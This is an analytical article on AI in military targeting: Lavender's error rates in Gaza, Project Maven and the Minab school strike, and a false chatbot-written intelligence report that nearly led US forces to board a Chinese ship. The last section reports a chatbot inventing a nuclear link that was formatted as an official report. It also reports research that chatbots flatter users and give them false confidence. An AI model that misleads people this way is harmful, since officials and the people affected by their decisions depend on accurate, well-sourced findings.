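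This 10% is the share of marked people who were marked wrongly, so Lavender's measured precision was 90%. It isn't comparable with SKYNET's 0.18%, which is a false alarm rate. As a share of all the other residents of Gaza, 3,700 wrongly marked people would be a false alarm rate of 0.16%, almost the same as for SKYNET's first random forest. The two systems' precision differs so much because the Israeli military was looking for tens of thousands of militants among 2.3 million people, while the NSA was looking for a few couriers among 55 million phones.

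### Twenty seconds per name

One of the sources, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant Lavender had probably made a mistake. B. said he had "zero added value as a human". At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days, compared with about three years at ten minutes per target.

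A short check can still be useful if it adds information, and listening to the voice could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife. But B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the check could not catch these. It would also miss cases where Lavender had flagged a civilian who shared a militant's name and nickname, or a civil defence worker whose calls resembled a militant's. More time would have helped only if officers had spent it on the intelligence behind the score. Before October 2023, several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed it off, according to sources in a Guardian report cited by Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*.

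The sources said the air force usually bombed the marked men at home at night, with their families there. Two sources said the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks. A strike based on a false alarm could therefore kill an innocent man and everyone in his house. The 10% also leaves out mistakes at later stages, such as bombing a house when the target was not inside.

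Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One argued that in a war the military had no time to investigate every junior militant and had to accept some errors. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger may well have affected officers' judgement, but that doesn't show that the software made fewer mistakes. The military would have had to compare the officers' decisions with the software's on the same names to establish that.

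### The military's denial and later research

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify it against the definitions in international law, and require commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. In June 2024 it added that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes", according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026).

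The directives may exist even if the officers are telling the truth about what they did. The military's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept. Abraham obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants. He said that his unit set the threshold and that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch could not be sure whether this system was Lavender or a closely related one, and could not document when or how widely the military used its digital tools.

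Research in 2026 explained the system more than it verified its error rate. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) discussed a paper in which they argue that using Lavender violates international humanitarian law. They said that Lavender does not carry out attacks, but feeds its results into other systems that schedule them. Rehak listed phone locations, payments, drone data and family relations among Lavender's inputs, but he credited the list to journalistic investigations, including Abraham's. His description therefore does not independently confirm what the officers said.

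*From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* explains that the widely repeated increase in its title refers to how fast The Gospel, a separate system that mostly suggests buildings, produced targets; strikes did not necessarily increase as much. The article also notes that nobody has independently audited the 10% figure for Lavender. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* observed that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

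It is also unclear how many of the 37,000 the military attacked. One of Abraham's sources said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two. Another said that, some weeks into the war, officers entered everyone Lavender had marked into the software that tracked targets to their homes. If the first source is right, much of the bombing came before the military approved Lavender's lists wholesale.

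In the opinion essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that the focus on accuracy is too narrow. He says that a more precise system can lead to more deaths because it makes many more attacks possible, and that we learn little about the total from the sign-off on each strike. This would be true even if Lavender's error rate were much lower than 10%.

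### Agreement with earlier judgments

Nobody had a verified list of couriers or militants. Both systems learned from labels that intelligence staff had assigned earlier, and their testers used judgments of the same kind. The accuracy they measured was therefore how often the systems agreed with those judgments, which could themselves be wrong.

Accounts of Lavender differ on how accurate its training labels were. Rehak says the software starts from a few "actually confirmed cases" of militants, while Human Rights Watch says it starts from people whom the military suspects of links to an armed group. An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. Software trained on these people will search for similar people. If the staff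 who check its results use the same loose definition of a militant, they will count each civil defence worker it finds as a correct result.

Suppose the staff checked 300 marked people and confirmed 270, which gives the reported 90%. If their files were wrong about one in ten of those 270, only 243 of the 300 were militants. Precision would then be 81%, assuming none of the 30 people they rejected was a militant. Checking 3,000 names against the same files would repeat the same mistakes. The larger sample would reduce only the chance error, which is already just three or four percentage points with 300 names.

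The staff also seem to have tested for a broader category than lawful targets. Abraham reports that they checked the sample for "affiliation with Hamas", which could cover a police officer or a civil servant in a territory that Hamas governed. The IDF's statement describes lawful targets as members of an organised armed group and people who take a direct part in hostilities. Some of the 90% counted as correct may therefore not have been lawful targets.

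Wrong labels can also make a system look worse than it is. The NSA assumed that its 100,000 random phones were harmless, so if SKYNET had flagged one that belonged to an unknown courier, the analysts would have counted it as a false alarm. Better evidence would have to come from a source outside the files, such as a captured membership list that neither the software nor the reviewers had used.

### When the threshold drops

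B. said the officers were under constant pressure to find more targets, and that on days when they had too few, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, and B. said the number changed with how broadly the military defined a Hamas operative. Under the broader definitions, the software started to mark police officers and civil defence staff.

The 10% came from a sample of people above whatever threshold applied at the time. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less, so a larger share of them will normally be errors. Suppose that 20,000 people are above the first threshold and 10% of them are errors, and that a lower threshold adds 17,000 people of whom 40% are errors. These are invented figures, but they add up to Lavender's reported peak:

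| Group | People marked | Wrongly marked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the first threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Added by the lower threshold | 17,000 | 6,800 | 40% |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 8,800 | 24% |

Even the 24% error rate is too low for the strikes that follow the lowering of the threshold. If officers lower it because they have run out of names above it, the next strikes will all be on people from the second group, where 40% are errors. An officer who remembers that Lavender is "90% accurate", and so expects 10% errors, would underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

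The error rate can also rise while the threshold stays the same. During the war, most people in Gaza had to leave their homes, and many lost, lent or replaced their phones. If Lavender used the features in the Unit 8200 commander's book, these moves and phone changes would have raised civilians' scores. To find out whether the error rate had risen, the military would have needed to draw a new sample from the most recently marked names and have people who did not know the scores check it.

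## Project Maven: from drone video in Somalia to the school strike in Minab

Project Maven, a US military programme begun in 2017, uses AI to find targets in drone video, satellite images and other surveillance. It mostly identifies vehicles, buildings and other objects, whereas SKYNET and Lavender scored people. American forces first used it against armed groups in Somalia, Iraq and Syria, and by 2026 it was their main software for planning strikes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Several groups of people had reviewed the target beforehand, but apparently none noticed that it was a school.

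### Finding objects and managing targets

Maven has two parts, computer-vision models and a program called the Maven Smart System. The models find objects such as vehicles in video and still images, which people used to do by eye. In War on the Rocks' *Targeting the Islamic State*, the targeting officer of a small Marine task force describes how slow this was in Iraq in 2016. His task force spent months working out which of the more than a hundred bunkers at a depot Islamic State was using. A drone circled over one small part of the site at a time while an analyst noted any activity. The officer then watched hours of video that at least two other people had already watched, and copied stills into PowerPoint. He believed that autonomous drones and AI could have cut the work from months to weeks.

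The models are faster than people but make more mistakes. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven may still find more objects than the analysts if they don't have time to watch all the video. For example, if the percentages are detection rates and the analysts watch only a fifth of the video, they would find about 17% of all the objects, while Maven would find 60% by processing all of it.

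However, a single accuracy figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms. A model that identifies 60 of 100 vehicles correctly may have overlooked the other 40 or reported them as military trucks. A farmer could be killed if the model reports his pickup as a military truck, whereas he comes to no harm if the model overlooks it.

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, merges surveillance data and manages the resulting targets. Google, the military's first partner on Maven, pulled out in 2018 after protests. The system draws on more than 150 data sources, according to Focus' *Провал розвідки і технологій*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, the journalist Katrina Manson compared it to "Google Earth for war", a map whose dots show what is at each location and whether it is friend or foe. Staff can plan a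 strike by clicking and dragging. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the system can also suggest targets and help rank them, and it uses LLMs such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

Computer vision can mistake one object for another. The Maven Smart System can also be wrong when no AI model has misread anything, because it may display a years-old database entry that nobody has corrected.

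### A vehicle near Barisha

Most public information about Maven's early use comes from Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* and from an analysis published in November 2026 by The Intercept and Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the analysis, reports that the military introduced Maven in Somalia, Iraq and Syria in December 2017. By then, US forces had spent more than a decade fighting al-Shabaab and other insurgents in Somalia with drones and raids. Developers trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars such as Iraq and Afghanistan.

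The number of strikes that relied on Maven is classified, but Manson's book revealed Maven's role in one. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most American surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, whom Shabibi calls Barakat. Barakat told the American radio network NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

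If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the error came afterwards, when someone had to decide whether the vehicle was a threat. Detection alone couldn't establish that, and a commander in the middle of a raid had little time to find out. Maven still contributed to the outcome, because without it the Americans might never have considered the vehicle. What else the commander knew about it is not public.

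In another case, the military first said it had used Maven and later seemed unsure. In February 2024, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said computer vision had helped identify the targets of recent strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) reports that Central Command then said it "did not know" whether it had used AI. If the military does not record which strikes used Maven, it cannot compare their results with those of other strikes.

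### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. The Intercept's version of the analysis, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The counts below come from a summary of that article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

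| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the extra deaths. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The remaining 19 extra deaths come from the rise in deaths per strike.

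The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31), but the rise may be due to chance. If the outcomes of the strikes were independent, a gap this large would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

The rules for strikes also changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions. Until then, the military had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. According to Bot Mutiny, the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the use of private contractors grew. Because Trump loosened the rules nine months before Maven arrived, the "before" period includes some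 strikes under the looser rules and is not a clean baseline for either change.

The number of strikes under later presidents suggests policy mattered more than software. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 in Biden's four years and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. The military still had Maven under Biden, as the strikes in Iraq showed, though how much it used Maven in Somalia is not public.

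The death counts are also uncertain because they rely largely on local reports. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only reports that Airwars rated as fair or that US forces had confirmed. US forces had confirmed five deaths. The new analysis counts 104 deaths in four years, so it probably includes weaker reports, unless Airwars has since revised its records.

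Shabibi acknowledged that other factors contributed and that establishing AI's role from a large sample was "nigh impossible", since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The counts are therefore weak evidence that Maven caused deaths. They are some evidence against the claim that it made strikes much safer, because deaths per strike should then have fallen unless the looser rules cancelled out the gain. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the summary of its reply contains no data to support this.

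### The strike on the school

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, on the morning of 28 February 2026. The school had told parents to collect their children because the war had begun, but many parents had not yet arrived.

Airwars (2026) identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April, the local prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus, and said this replaced an earlier count of 168. Livingstone's (2026) *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 deaths, Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives over 170, and the headline of Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* gives 175. Airwars' figure is the best supported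 because its researchers matched names across dozens of sources and counted only people they could confirm independently of the Iranian government.

The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The US government had not publicly accepted that finding by September, when UN investigators said there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

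Most of what is known about the Pentagon's full inquiry comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. In September, they described it as nearly complete. In mid-October, advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth were planning to withhold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained provisions meant to force its release. News coverage up to mid-November mentioned no release.

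### The record that nobody corrected

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military. Satellite images show that a wall separating the school from the rest of the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Livingstone cites. The school also had its own entrances, a playground and sports markings years before the strike. The US military's target database still listed the building as an IRGC facility.

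In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency is supposed to replace it with an automated system, MARS, but is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

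According to the New York Times, the images used for the strike were seven years old. Newer images would have helped, but the age of the images does not fully explain the error, since the wall was already there in 2019. Albergotti notes that reviewers had little reason to doubt the site was military unless they compared current images with older ones. A wall and a second entrance are easy to overlook in a single picture, especially one already labelled as part of a military base.

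### A thousand targets in a few days

In late February, after talks with Iran collapsed, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The newspaper's sources, officials who had taken part in the Pentagon's inquiry, blamed the school strike on an accumulation of smaller decisions and said the administration's order had left staff less time to finalise targets.

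Staff had to assess and approve these targets within days, according to The New Indian Express, which reconstructed the process from Bloomberg's reporting. A single team working around the clock for three days would have had about four minutes per target. Several teams working in parallel would have had longer, and staff already had a target list that Central Command had been compiling for decades.

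Maven made this pace possible. When preparing target lists in earlier conflicts, staff spent hours checking whether each target fit the operation's objectives. Maven cut much of that work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff also expected Maven to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

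Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the building. Confidence that it was a military site remained high throughout, according to The New Indian Express. Reviewers would normally have looked at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for a computer-vision comparison of satellite images from different dates, but the former officials who described this procedure to Albergotti did not know whether anyone had done so.

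US doctrine also provides for "target vetting", an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but according to The Decoder it remains unclear whether it vetted them in this sense.

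The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm could also have objected to the target if they had had more staff. These teams map where civilians live, assess whether they are likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. The Pentagon had cut their staff by about 90%, according to Focus, and Central Command's team reportedly went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Newswav reports that Central Command restored a handful of posts during the war, but not exactly how many or whether they were filled before the strike. Wes Bryant, a former adviser to the programme who lost his job in the cuts, told ProPublica that the military had finally been getting serious about reforms before Hegseth made "lethality" a top priority.

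### Old data, haste or Maven

Former military officials told Albergotti in March that people, not AI, were to blame. The compound was a fixed site that Central Command had probably kept on its list for years, while the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Analysts had failed to spot the changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or not entered it in the database. Software might have done better, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

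This account convincingly explains where the error came from, though the later reports show that one analyst did spot the changes. It doesn't explain why the error wasn't corrected before the strike. The officials from the Pentagon's inquiry listed overreliance on AI among the causes, alongside outdated intelligence, haste and cuts to staff working on civilian harm. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's first director, had warned in the same March article of a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

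Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and said that nothing showed its software had caused the error, according to Zee News. Its statement and the officials' account could both be true. If Central Command's staff expected Maven to catch outdated records but Palantir had not built it to do so, the software could have worked as designed while nobody checked the records.

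That would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias. If Maven had no function for finding outdated records, the absence of a warning was not evidence that the school's record was correct. Palantir added such a function after the strike, which suggests that Maven did not have an adequate one before.

There is less evidence that an LLM chose the school. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a narrower role, in which Claude only scanned and summarised documents. The public accounts do not say that Claude suggested this building, and if its entry came from an old target list, the military didn't need an LLM to find it.

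The strike might still have happened without Maven, because the wrong entry would still have been in the database and a slower campaign might have hit the school on a later day. But without Maven, planners would have struggled to prepare 1,000 targets in the time available, and with fewer targets they could have spent longer on each. Judging how much the haste mattered requires knowing how long each reviewer spent on the building and what they looked at. The Pentagon's inquiry may have established this, but the officials' published accounts do not include it.

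Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its own intelligence, and that the military had neglected targeting as a career for two decades. By 2017, he could barely find people to fill the posts. On this view, the military used Maven to speed up work it had too few skilled people to do, and it needed more of them to check the larger number of targets.

### When five reviews amount to one

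Five reviews of a target are much safer than one only if the reviewers don't all miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer misses a wrong target 20% of the time. If their checks are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about one in 3,100. But if they all rely on the same database entry and miss an error whenever that entry is misleading, the combined miss rate stays near 20%, and the last four reviews add almost no protection.

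Most real reviews fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *c* be the share of wrong targets for which the shared record misleads everyone. In the remaining cases, each reviewer misses the error independently at a rate *r*. To keep each reviewer's overall miss rate at 20%, choose *r* so that *c* + (1 − *c*)*r* = 0.2. Then:

chance that all five miss = *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*⁵

The table gives the result for several values of *c*, and for ten reviewers as well as five.

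| Wrong targets for which the record misleads everyone | All five miss | All ten miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.032% | 0.00001% |
| 2% | 2.02% | 2.00% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Even if the record misleads everyone in only 2% of cases, all five reviewers miss an error about 60 times as often as they would if their checks were independent. Looking up a second source then helps much more than doubling the number of reviewers, which barely helps because the same record misleads the extra five.

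The reviewers of the Minab strike had different jobs, which can make their checks look more independent than they were. A military lawyer judges whether a strike on the target as described would be lawful. If the target is described as an "IRGC facility", the lawyer may answer that question correctly without discovering that the building is a school. A commander who sees that four specialists have approved the target has even less reason to question the description, although their approvals may add no new evidence about the building.

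New evidence does not always make a check independent either. The Marine officer in Iraq describes another strike, in which four men walked into a house just before aircraft were due to bomb it. The drone video was too poor to show whether they were armed. He told the strike liaison that they were probably with Islamic State, because earlier intelligence indicated the group was using the house. The strike went ahead, and he later wrote that he was not certain who the men were. He may well have been right, but his assessment came mostly from the intelligence that had made the house a target, so the video provided little independent check.

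An independent check of the school would have needed information from outside the target database, such as the analyst's note, the business listings or a comparison of old and new images. The civilian-harm team was well placed to find this information because its job was to ask who lived and worked near a target. At ten minutes per target, one person would need about 21 eight-hour days to check 1,000 targets, while ten people would need just over two. Nobody knows whether a full team would have spotted the school, but it could have looked at every target in the few days available.

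### Changes to Maven after the strike

By September 2026, Palantir had added functions that "re-review underlying intelligence" for reasons to disqualify a target and for inaccuracies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies, according to Zee News. Zee News does not say how many of these were real errors or how many errors the functions missed, so their accuracy is unknown.

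Their usefulness will also depend on which records they can search. If they search only MIDB, they may find contradictions within it but can't detect an entry that is consistent and wrong. They could catch a case like Minab if they can also read analysts' notes in other systems. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. This would be closer to an independent check, though public maps also have errors and gaps, and many military sites have a school or clinic nearby. People would have to investigate the alerts, and the reports on the new functions do not mention Central Command hiring anyone to do it.

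## A false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, written with a chatbot

In the spring of 2026, an American analyst used a chatbot to produce an intelligence report that turned out to be false, and the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of it. This happened during the same war as the strike on the school in Minab, which relied on an old record that nobody had corrected. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

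The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest (the list of its cargo). The chatbot combined public information with signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Just before the planned boarding, officials looked into the report and discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake.

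### What CNN's sources support

CNN relied on unnamed sources, and not all of them confirmed every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints most of the passages in which CNN said how many sources it had. The last row comes from Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*.

| Detail | Sources cited by CNN |
|---|---|
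| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| Chatbots had produced hallucinations elsewhere in US intelligence | One |

The account of the plan to intercept the ship is fairly well supported for an anonymous one, but the claim that it risked war is one person's opinion. An armed boarding would have been a serious provocation, though the result would have depended partly on China's response. The United States made a similar mistake without a chatbot in 1993, when it accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China protested but had agreed to the search, so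 that case was less dangerous than a boarding by force would have been.

CNN got no response to its request for comment from the Pentagon or from Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based command where the intelligence on the manifest originated. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, later asked for inspectors general to investigate this episode and the Minab strike, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter relied on press reports, so it does not independently confirm CNN's account.

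### The cargo, the tool and the late discovery

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell what kind of error the chatbot made. It may have misread an entry for equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, or it may have invented a detail. Anyone who opened the manifest could have caught an invented item, but it might have taken an engineer to recognise that a real item was harmless.

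CNN also could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. If so, the chatbot's accuracy may depend little on which kind it was.

News accounts differ on how the signals intelligence reached the chatbot, which would affect what the analyst could see. According to Report (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency that follows CNN's wording closely, the chatbot combined public information with signals intelligence "in government holdings". According to The Indian Express, the analyst fed the mixture into the chatbot. If Report is right, the chatbot could probably search classified files, and the analyst may never have read the documents behind the answer. If The Indian Express is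 right, the analyst had the documents and could have kept track of which material was public and which was signals intelligence. Report's version is closer to CNN's text, so it is more likely to be right.

It is also unclear why officials took a closer look. They may always check the original sources before a boarding, in which case the check worked, although dangerously late. But if one official happened to be suspicious, the next false report could get through. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has disclosed which checks the report passed before it reached the people preparing the operation, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake.

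### What each query removed

News coverage of the episode shows how easily details about sources are lost when someone rewrites a text. In CNN's account, the same person called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". The Indian Express and TechRadar both attribute the second remark to another source, so their readers would think that two people had made these remarks. TechRadar's headline also referred to nuclear arms instead of components of a nuclear weapons programme.

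The analyst's first query probably caused a similar loss. A manifest, a shipping website and an intercepted phone call can all be wrong, but for different reasons. The shipper writes the manifest and may describe the goods vaguely or lie about them. The website may have copied its information from elsewhere. The person on the phone may be mistaken or talking about another shipment. An analyst who reads the three separately can judge how far to trust each and notice if one merely repeats another.

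An LLM processes all three as one stretch of text. Its answer may draw on any part of that text without showing which passage supports which claim, or that the model itself added the link between two passages. References don't solve this, because if neither document connects the goods to a nuclear programme, the reader still has to notice that the chatbot made the connection.

Suppose, for example, that a manifest lists vacuum pumps, which both uranium enrichment plants and food packagers use. Suppose also that 1 in 10,000 comparable shipments is for a nuclear weapons programme, and that those shipments are 20 times as likely as harmless ones to list pumps. The pumps then raise the probability that the shipment is for a weapons programme from 0.01% to about 0.2%. An intercepted call that is equally strong evidence would raise it to about 4%, if the call is independent of the manifest. If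 the caller was only reading from the manifest, the probability stays at about 0.2%. These figures are invented, but they show why a reader needs to know where each piece of evidence came from. Someone who is told only that the ship "is carrying nuclear components" can't work out either probability.

The second query added no evidence, but it made the claim look more reliable by formatting it as a standard intelligence report. In a chat window, readers can see the user's question and know that a chatbot wrote the answer. A standard intelligence report looks the same whether an analyst or a chatbot wrote it, and military officials trust the format because they expect an analyst to have weighed the sources. Officials discovered the chatbot's role only when they investigated further, so the report apparently did not make it clear.

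### Directive 203 and two versions of one report

American intelligence agencies had rules against this kind of loss long before they had chatbots. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence reissued in 2015, analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources and methods, explain how uncertain their main judgements are, and separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements. They should also consider alternative explanations.

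The directive assigns probability ranges to ordinary words. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80% and "remote" means 1 to 5%. The directive treats an analyst's confidence separately, because a judgement that something is 50% likely can rest on excellent evidence or almost none.

Here is a short report on an invented ship, the *Harbour Lily*, without any of these marks:

> The *Harbour Lily* is carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Its cargo includes 40 vacuum pumps of a type used in uranium enrichment. Intercepted communications confirm that the recipient is awaiting the shipment.

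The next version uses the same evidence but follows the directive:

> The *Harbour Lily*'s manifest lists 40 vacuum pumps. The shipper wrote the manifest, and nobody has inspected the cargo. Both enrichment plants and food packagers use such pumps. In one intercepted call, a man who may work for the recipient asked when "the equipment" would arrive, but he did not name the ship or the equipment. A chatbot suggested that he meant the pumps. An analyst has read both documents and found nothing in either that confirms this. We judge that there is a remote chance (1–5%) that the pumps are for a nuclear weapons programme. We have low confidence in this judgement because we do not know the pumps' model or the recipient's business. An ordinary commercial sale would explain the same evidence.

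The second version is about three times as long and would lead to different decisions. An officer who reads it would probably ask for the pumps' model number before sending anyone to board the ship. The first version gives the officer nothing to ask about, and its use of "confirm" makes a vague phone call sound like a second source for the claim about nuclear components.

Directive 203 would not have solved the problem by itself. It is not public whether the analyst's report counted as an analytic product under the directive, and a chatbot can imitate the marks. If a user asks for a report in the style of Directive 203, the chatbot can write "we have low confidence" although nobody has judged the evidence, and can describe a source's reliability without any information about that source. The marks protect a reader only if an analyst has made those assessments. Giving the reference number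 of each intercept would make this easier to check, because a second person could compare the intercept with the text.

### Asking a chatbot to support a hypothesis

CNN's account does not include the analyst's exact question. The wording could have mattered a lot, because "What is this ship carrying?" and "Find evidence that this ship is carrying nuclear components" can produce very different answers from the same files. Andrew Moore, a former adviser to US Central Command, has illustrated the danger of the second kind of question with a model that returns thousands of apparent confirmations.

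Thousands of messages that seem to confirm a claim can provide almost no evidence for it. Suppose an agency holds a million messages about shipping in a region, and 0.3% of them could be read as hints that a given ship is carrying a nuclear cargo, even if the ship is harmless. A chatbot asked to find support for that claim would return 3,000 messages. If the ship were carrying a nuclear cargo and ten messages discussed it, the chatbot would return 3,010. The analyst would see an overwhelming number of confirmations either way, and only the ten genuine messages would help distinguish the two cases.

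A better way to search is to ask how the evidence would differ if the hypothesis were false. The CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed a method for this called the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists several explanations, compares each piece of evidence with all of them, and gives the most weight to evidence that contradicts one of them. For the *Harbour Lily*, the analyst could ask the chatbot to search just as hard for signs of an ordinary commercial sale. The analyst could also run the original query on several ships that inspectors had already found harmless, to see how many "confirmations" to expect by chance.

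Chatbots can encourage one-sided searching even when the user doesn't intend it, because they tend to agree with the user. In February 2026, researchers at Princeton found that these "sycophantic" answers give people false confidence and keep them within their existing beliefs, according to Defense One (2026). Researchers at Wharton reported in January that people who use LLMs spend less and less time checking the results. These users sometimes followed the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

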